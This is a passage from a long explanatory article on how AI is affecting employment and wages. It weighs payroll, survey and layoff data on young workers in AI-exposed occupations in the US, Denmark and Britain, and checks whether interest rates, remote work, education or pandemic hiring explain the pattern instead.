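Furman writes that he would not be the person he is without that first job and the mentoring he received from Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. Sahm pointed out on X that Furman's former staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab and run economic policy at the Treasury. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it empowering that a senior person no longer has to depend on anyone, but she fears that too few young experts will be ready to replace the old ones.

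Each employer's incentives make this worse. Most of the Council's staff leave within a few years, so other employers get most of the benefit of their training. The Council used to get useful work from juniors in return, but if AI does that work, training them becomes a pure cost. Consulting firms and software companies are also tempted to hire experienced workers whom others have trained instead of training beginners themselves. If every employer does this, there will be no experienced workers to hire.

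The juniors who remain may also learn less. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by similar proportions among junior and senior engineers, so the company had no obvious reason to keep only the senior ones. But programmers learn from colleagues' comments on their code, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Payroll records are needed to show whether beginners are losing jobs nationally.

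Sahm agrees with Furman that it would be a waste to have young economists look after machines all day. She sees this as a flaw in job design that employers could fix. For example, they could have juniors question the AI's conclusions and attend the meetings where senior people use those conclusions. That would take senior people's time, and the employer would again bear the cost while others shared the benefit.

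### When companies blame AI

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, the most for that month since 2022, and attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts. In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 cuts to AI (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report December 2025*, 2026).

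AI's share of the total has grown partly because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 293,753 cuts in 2025 because of the Trump administration's efforts to shrink the federal government, and such cuts have largely stopped. The AI figure is also small compared with ordinary job losses. American employers laid off or dismissed about 1.7 million people a month in 2025, so 142,393 cuts over eleven months would be less than 1 per cent of the usual number.

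The figures are based on the reasons companies give, and companies have motives for naming AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a firm is automating than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some firms are cutting jobs anyway. A technology company may also dismiss people to free up money for data centres, in which case AI has in a sense caused the layoffs, even though it isn't doing the work of the people who left.

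Some companies cite AI as a reason for job cuts because of what they expect it to do. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that, according to Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, the companies citing AI in November included insurers and consumer-goods makers, which tied it to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Such plans can fail, as Commonwealth Bank found when its calls kept rising. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

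To show that AI caused a layoff, researchers would need evidence that the company would otherwise have kept the workers and that AI now does their work. They could compare the company with similar ones that had not adopted AI, and check whether the company maintained its output without refilling the jobs or contracting them out. Layoff announcements rarely contain enough detail for this. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast that an employer's plan should name the work AI changes.

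Announcements can also miss jobs that AI has removed. Most of the Council's staff are on temporary appointments, so a chair who wanted only ten people could cut the other twenty-five jobs without layoffs by not replacing people as they leave.

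## Payroll and vacancy records: which occupations are shrinking or growing

Payroll records can show that an employer is shrinking by not replacing people who leave, even if it announces nothing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to AI.

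They found no sign of mass job losses among workers of all ages taken together. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 per cent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent.

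Nearly half of the 19 per cent figure comes from growth in other occupations, so it is not the proportion of young programmers and call-centre staff who have lost their jobs. Young people who already had exposed jobs mostly kept them, since the rate at which they left fell after 2022 by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. The change came from employers hiring fewer beginners.

### Automating uses and helping uses

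If AI is responsible, young workers should do worst in occupations where it replaces their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as automation or augmentation. They compared occupations by both kinds of use and by total use in a single comparison.

Only automation was associated with a clear fall in young people's employment. Occupations that scored one standard deviation above average for automation (higher than roughly five in six occupations) had about 10 per cent less growth in jobs for 22 to 25-year-olds. The effect was about 4 per cent for workers aged 26 to 30 and too small to detect for those over 50. In occupations where people used Claude mainly as a helper, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster, by about 2 per cent for each standard deviation increase in that use.

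This is the best evidence in the paper that AI has something to do with the gap, because higher interest rates or poor schooling would not obviously hurt beginners more in jobs where people delegate tasks to Claude. But those tasks may be the simple, well-documented ones that firms were already sending abroad or doing without. The records do not show whether a job was lost for those reasons or because of AI.

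Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. A new accountant knows the rules, and an experienced one also knows which clients tend to hide things. Jobs for beginners grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. The link between tacit knowledge and faster job growth for experienced workers held up better.

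### What has changed since 2025

The first version of the study, published in August 2025, quickly became the standard reference for people worried about entry-level jobs. It found a 13 per cent relative fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, and the November version put the fall at 16 per cent. The new figure of 19 per cent measures something different, so it does not continue that series.

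The earlier figures came from comparisons within firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at whether the number of young employees in a firm's exposed jobs fell relative to the number in its other jobs in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as losing a big contract. The 19 per cent figure is not adjusted for such effects. On the same unadjusted measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so the gap has widened by 4 points in a year.

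The comparison within firms now gives weaker results. The researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations from workers' own histories. With the new data, young people's employment is about 7 per cent lower than it would otherwise be in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and about 11 per cent lower in the next fifth. Under the first version's stricter rules for selecting firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth drops to about 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, while the estimate for the next fifth is about 12 per cent. The effects on older workers are close to zero.

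Oddly, the jobs most exposed to AI show a smaller effect than slightly less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reported employment growth for young workers in the occupations where AI mostly helps. The new version softens this claim, describing employment there as "flat or rising", and with more recent Claude data the pattern for young workers is mixed. Augmentation may be protecting experienced workers without creating many openings for beginners.

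### Interest rates, the pandemic, taxes and remote work

ChatGPT's effect on hiring is hard to measure because several other changes happened around the time it was released. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms thought they had hired too many people during the pandemic, a tax change had made software development more expensive, and many offices had gone partly remote. Each of these could have reduced hiring of beginners in office jobs even without AI.

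Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in the relevant way. The table shows how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The data come from firms whose records go back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth | Margin of error |
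|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | ± 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | ± 8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15 points | ± 9 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 points | ± 8 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points | ± 10 |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and graduates together | 8 points | ± 11 |

Interest rates make no difference to the gap, and the occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020, which mainly affected makers of goods, so it may miss what the 2022 increases did to software companies that had relied on cheap money from investors. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and then fell.

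Hiring after the pandemic explains part of the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because employers kept office staff on while restaurants and shops closed. That lead had disappeared by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their excess hiring, the relative decline should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

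This explanation is still tempting for software because job adverts for developers on the website Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, and most of the collapse that followed came before the end of 2023. AI coding tools then did little more than suggest the next few lines of code, so few firms could have replaced junior programmers with them. The widening of the gap in 2025 and 2026, when the tools could do whole tasks, is therefore better evidence of an AI effect than its appearance in 2023.

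The tax explanation concerns Section 174 of the American tax code. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over several years instead of taking it at once, which raised the tax bills of firms that employ many programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no direct measure of how much each firm was affected, so they dropped computer occupations from the data, which left the gap essentially unchanged, and then technology firms, which made it slightly smaller. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, and the gap has widened since, though firms can take time to start hiring again. A tax rule about research is also unlikely to explain why there are fewer jobs for young receptionists.

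Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose senior staff work from home has less reason to hire them. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online career profiles and job adverts and found that the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires mostly disappeared once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on ADP's records and found that AI exposure accounted for the fall and remote work for none of it. They attribute the disagreement to the data, but they also measured seniority by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a score based on the role. In ADP's records, young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people cannot do at home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the results from two good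 datasets conflict on whether it is most of it.

Education is the strongest objection to the AI explanation, because the gap halves when the comparison allows for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their studies. Alternatively, AI may be particularly good at what universities teach, so that allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The second view has some support, since exposed jobs also declined among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees. AI could therefore account for anywhere from almost none of the gap to the full 18 points, with the middle of that range more likely than either end.

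### Whether the gap is national

ADP's clients include too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops, restaurants and hotels, to represent American employers as a whole. If young people have moved to small firms or start-ups, those moves would appear in the records as lost jobs.

The American Community Survey, a very large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP records. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13 points less in ADP. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of over 20 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the government survey shows young people in exposed jobs, such as office work in hospitals, doing far better than those in unexposed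 jobs, while ADP shows them doing slightly worse. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its 2024 answers explains some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

Another government survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, gives a result closer to ADP's. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young people's employment in highly exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. The relative shortfall is about 12 or 13 per cent. But the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, so their position is worse mainly by comparison with others. In the earlier downturns that the paper examines, employment in exposed jobs fell for young and old alike. The current pattern is therefore unusual, which gives some support to the idea that something is affecting beginners in particular.

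So the direction of the change probably holds nationwide, but its size is probably smaller than 19 per cent, with the clearest losses in white-collar industries.

### Studies that find little

Several groups have looked for an effect of AI on the American labour market and found almost nothing. The Budget Lab at Yale repeats its analysis regularly. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the 2025 edition, which measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk, but the proportions in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs stayed remarkably steady. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the edition of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or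 unemployment.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. McCrory said that unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, 2026). He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He added that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's task database.

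McCrory's analysis builds on a paper he wrote with Maxim Massenkoff, which Anthropic published in March. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 per cent who have no exposure. They estimate that the method could detect an increase of about 1 percentage point relative to the unexposed group. Unemployment in the exposed group is around 3 per cent, so the number of unemployed workers in that group could rise by about a third before the method detected it. The method would detect a white-collar equivalent of the Great Recession, when American unemployment doubled.

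Massenkoff and McCrory also found that, since ChatGPT's launch, the rate at which 22 to 25-year-olds start jobs in exposed occupations has been 14 per cent lower than in 2022, relative to jobs with no exposure. The fall is only just statistically significant, and they found none among older workers. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed.

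The table shows how differently these studies were built. It includes a Danish one, discussed below.

| Study | Records | Period | Workers | Result | Smallest effect it could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls | November 2022 to June 2026 | Ages 22 to 25, most and least exposed fifths | Growth 18 points lower in exposed jobs | About 7 points |
| Anthropic, unemployment | Monthly government survey | From 2016 to early 2026 | All ages | No significant difference | About 1 point of unemployment |
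| Anthropic, job starts | Monthly government survey | After ChatGPT, against 2022 | Ages 22 to 25 | 14 per cent fewer starts in exposed jobs | About 14 per cent |
| Yale Budget Lab | Mix of occupations | Since November 2022 | All ages | No clear link with AI | Would miss a change of 1 per cent of jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish official records | To December 2024 | 11 exposed occupations | No effect on pay or hours | About 2 per cent |

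The last column explains most of the apparent conflict in the United States. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs in 2022. If 21 of every 100 of those jobs are now missing, the loss is about 1 per cent of all employment. A loss that small would barely show up in a measure of the whole country's mix of occupations, which changes from year to year for many other reasons.

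Unemployment is an even less sensitive test. The survey sorts unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one does not count as an unemployed programmer. Others who cannot find a first job take a different kind of work or go back to university, so they are not counted either. Like *Canaries*, McCrory sees no general loss of jobs but says that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has softened. Any disagreement between them is about what to expect next.

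Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested more directly whether new graduates are having trouble finding work of any kind. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when a graduating class usually looks for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider rate had not jumped in 2026 either. They found some sign of higher unemployment among graduates in occupations that allow remote work.

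*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports worse outcomes for a narrower group, graduates whose subjects are most exposed to AI. They were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first, and their earnings were 13 per cent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The two results are compatible. Most graduates did not study the most exposed subjects, so the average for all graduates can stay steady while computer science graduates struggle. Someone who takes a café job after failing to find work as a programmer also counts as employed.

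### Denmark and Britain

The Danish evidence is a more serious challenge to the idea that AI has already eliminated many jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly official records of their pay and hours. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, workers reported being more productive, and many had new tasks that involved AI. Yet the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. Its estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent.

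An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs, heavy users and workplaces that had invested a lot. ADP's records for the same two years already showed a 13-point gap for young Americans. These findings conflict, because the Danish study was precise enough to detect an effect a fraction of that size.

Part of the difference between the Danish and American results may come from the method. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with those that did not. A survey of workers leaves out people whom no employer hired, and if AI had made all Danish firms more cautious about hiring beginners, comparing firms would not reveal it. Their workplace results should still have picked up any firm that replaced juniors with chatbots. The simplest reading is that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not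 reduce employment in Denmark. If so, either AI affected American firms sooner, or much of the early American gap had other causes. The Danish records stop before companies began to use agents that can complete long tasks alone, so they offer little evidence about 2026.

British evidence is closer to the American. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London studied career profiles and job adverts from 2021 to 2025. He estimated that firms with highly exposed workforces cut employment by 4.5 per cent relative to other firms, and junior positions by 5.8 per cent. They were also much less likely to advertise new jobs. The fall in junior jobs is larger than the Danish limit and far smaller than ADP's headline figure. AI may not explain all of these declines. British interest rates rose sharply in those years, and the firms AI affects most, such as those in technology and consulting, also do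 badly when businesses cut spending.

Job adverts are a weaker record than payrolls. Generative AI makes adverts almost effortless to write, so employers may post more of them without meaning to hire, which would hide a fall in demand. Career profiles underrepresent cleaners and carers, who are much less likely than office workers to keep one. Neither source provides much evidence about the jobs on Imas's list.

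### Care, teaching and hospitality

Many relational jobs have grown since 2022, though this may not mean that the relational sector is emerging as predicted. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of registered nurses rose 7 per cent between May 2022 and May 2024, from about 3.07 million to 3.28 million, and the number of home health and personal care aides rose 14 per cent, from about 3.5 million to nearly 4 million. Total employment grew by about 4 per cent over the same period. In 2025, health care and social assistance added hundreds of thousands of jobs, while the rest of the American economy lost jobs overall.

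Ageing accounts for much of the growth in nursing. Older people use far more health care than the young, and the number of Americans aged 65 and over grew by about 6 per cent between 2022 and 2024, close to the growth in the number of nurses. Nursing would probably have grown at about the same rate without chatbots.

The number of aides grew more than twice as fast as the number of older people, so ageing alone cannot explain the growth. Public money probably helps explain it. Medicaid, the government health programme for people on low incomes, pays for about two-thirds of home care in the United States, and in 2021 Congress gave states extra money to expand it. Families have also moved away from nursing homes, which are expensive and which many people came to fear during the pandemic. The home care workforce was already growing before ChatGPT, and it more than doubled in the decade to 2023,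 according to PHI, a research group that studies care workers.

Childcare and hospitality were still recovering from pandemic job losses when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. American childcare centres lost about a third of their staff in the spring of 2020 and had not replaced them all by the end of 2022. Federal grants of $24 billion, which ended in September 2023, kept many centres open. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses employed nearly a million fewer people in November 2022 than before the pandemic and did not regain the old level until March 2024. Growth in hospitality jobs since ChatGPT's launch therefore mostly reflects recovery from the pandemic.

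Schools have added staff even though they have fewer pupils. Public school enrolment fell by more than a million between 2019 and 2022, while Congress gave schools about $190 billion in pandemic aid, which they had to commit by September 2024. Parents might well want smaller classes permanently, as Imas would expect, but the aid paid for some of the extra teachers, tutors and counsellors. With births falling, government forecasters expect slightly fewer elementary and high school teachers in 2034 than in 2024.

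These records are consistent with Imas's theory, since nursing and home care have grown partly because the country is rich enough to pay for them through taxes and insurance. But the records don't show that AI has raised demand for human contact. Evidence for that would be spending on care and hospitality growing faster among people whose incomes AI has raised, or in places where AI has made other things cheaper. The next few years may show how much home care jobs depend on public money, because Congress voted in 2025 to cut federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years. If home care shrinks while the number of older people keeps rising, government budgets matter more to those jobs than customers' preference for human company.

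AI may already be affecting relational jobs by changing who applies for them. If many of the graduates whom the Census Bureau found going into lower-paying sectors are working in restaurants and nurseries, AI would be increasing the number of relational workers by closing off better-paid careers. Hospitality jobs would grow, as Imas predicts, but with the pressure on pay that Jasmine Sun fears.

### Wages before employment?

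In *The Economics of Intelligence* (November 2026), Imas, Koh and Legg predict that AI's impact will show up in wages before employment. If they are right, AI could be affecting workers' pay even while employment holds steady.

AI could lower pay in an occupation without reducing the number of workers. Suppose an insurance company pays a claims handler $60,000 a year, and AI then makes the job so much easier that the company could find someone to do it for $52,000. The company can stop giving raises instead of dismissing anyone. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the handler's pay will be worth about $52,000 in today's money after five years. Other insurers are in the same position, so the handler cannot earn more by moving. The number of claims handlers would not change.

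Employment may also fall before pay does. Employers dislike cutting pay because it demoralises staff, and they may be equally reluctant to offer a newcomer less than colleagues received for the same job last year. A firm that needs less labour will then keep its pay scale and hire fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this might explain their results. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen well behind, but their base pay has followed much the same path as everyone else's. Starting pay for new recruits of that age has no obvious relation to AI exposure.

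Other American data better fit Imas, Koh and Legg's prediction that AI affects wages before employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used records of Claude use to measure which ones had adopted AI. Real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the exposed occupations, but they detected no effect on employment.

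The pay advantage of graduates has shrunk as well. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) presents research showing that graduates earned about 87 per cent more than other workers in 2022 and about 78 per cent more in 2026. The researchers estimate that employers' demand for graduates relative to other workers is in its first sustained fall since their data began in 1914. Slower wage growth in occupations with high AI exposure, where graduates are concentrated, accounts for only about 28 per cent of the drop in graduates' pay advantage.

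One of those causes is probably the shortage of workers after the pandemic, when restaurants and warehouses had to raise pay quickly while many office workers received raises below inflation. Low-paid jobs also tend to have low exposure to AI, so the shortage would make exposed occupations appear to have fallen behind. Edlich and Slok's data cover those years, so they have the same problem. The graduates in the Census Bureau's study earned less and were less likely to have a job, so they fit neither order neatly.

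Some studies have found no fall in wages. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on Danish earnings, even in occupations where pay is flexible. ProMarket reports that Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston found output, employment and wages all rising in the American industries most exposed to AI, though most of the extra revenue went to profits. Their result suggests that AI has not reduced pay across whole industries, but pay could still have fallen in some occupations within them, such as claims handling.

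Whether pay or employment changes first may depend on a worker's experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for older and young workers alike. Older workers' employment in those jobs did not fall behind, so their pay has changed before their employment, as Imas, Koh and Legg predict, while for beginners employment has changed first. That makes sense, because a firm can easily decide not to hire someone, while an experienced employee is expensive to replace and can be kept on with smaller raises.

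ADP's pay figures leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up a large part of what many workers exposed to AI earn. A company can cut a bonus without cutting the salary, so a fall in experienced workers' pay would probably appear first in the pay that ADP leaves out.
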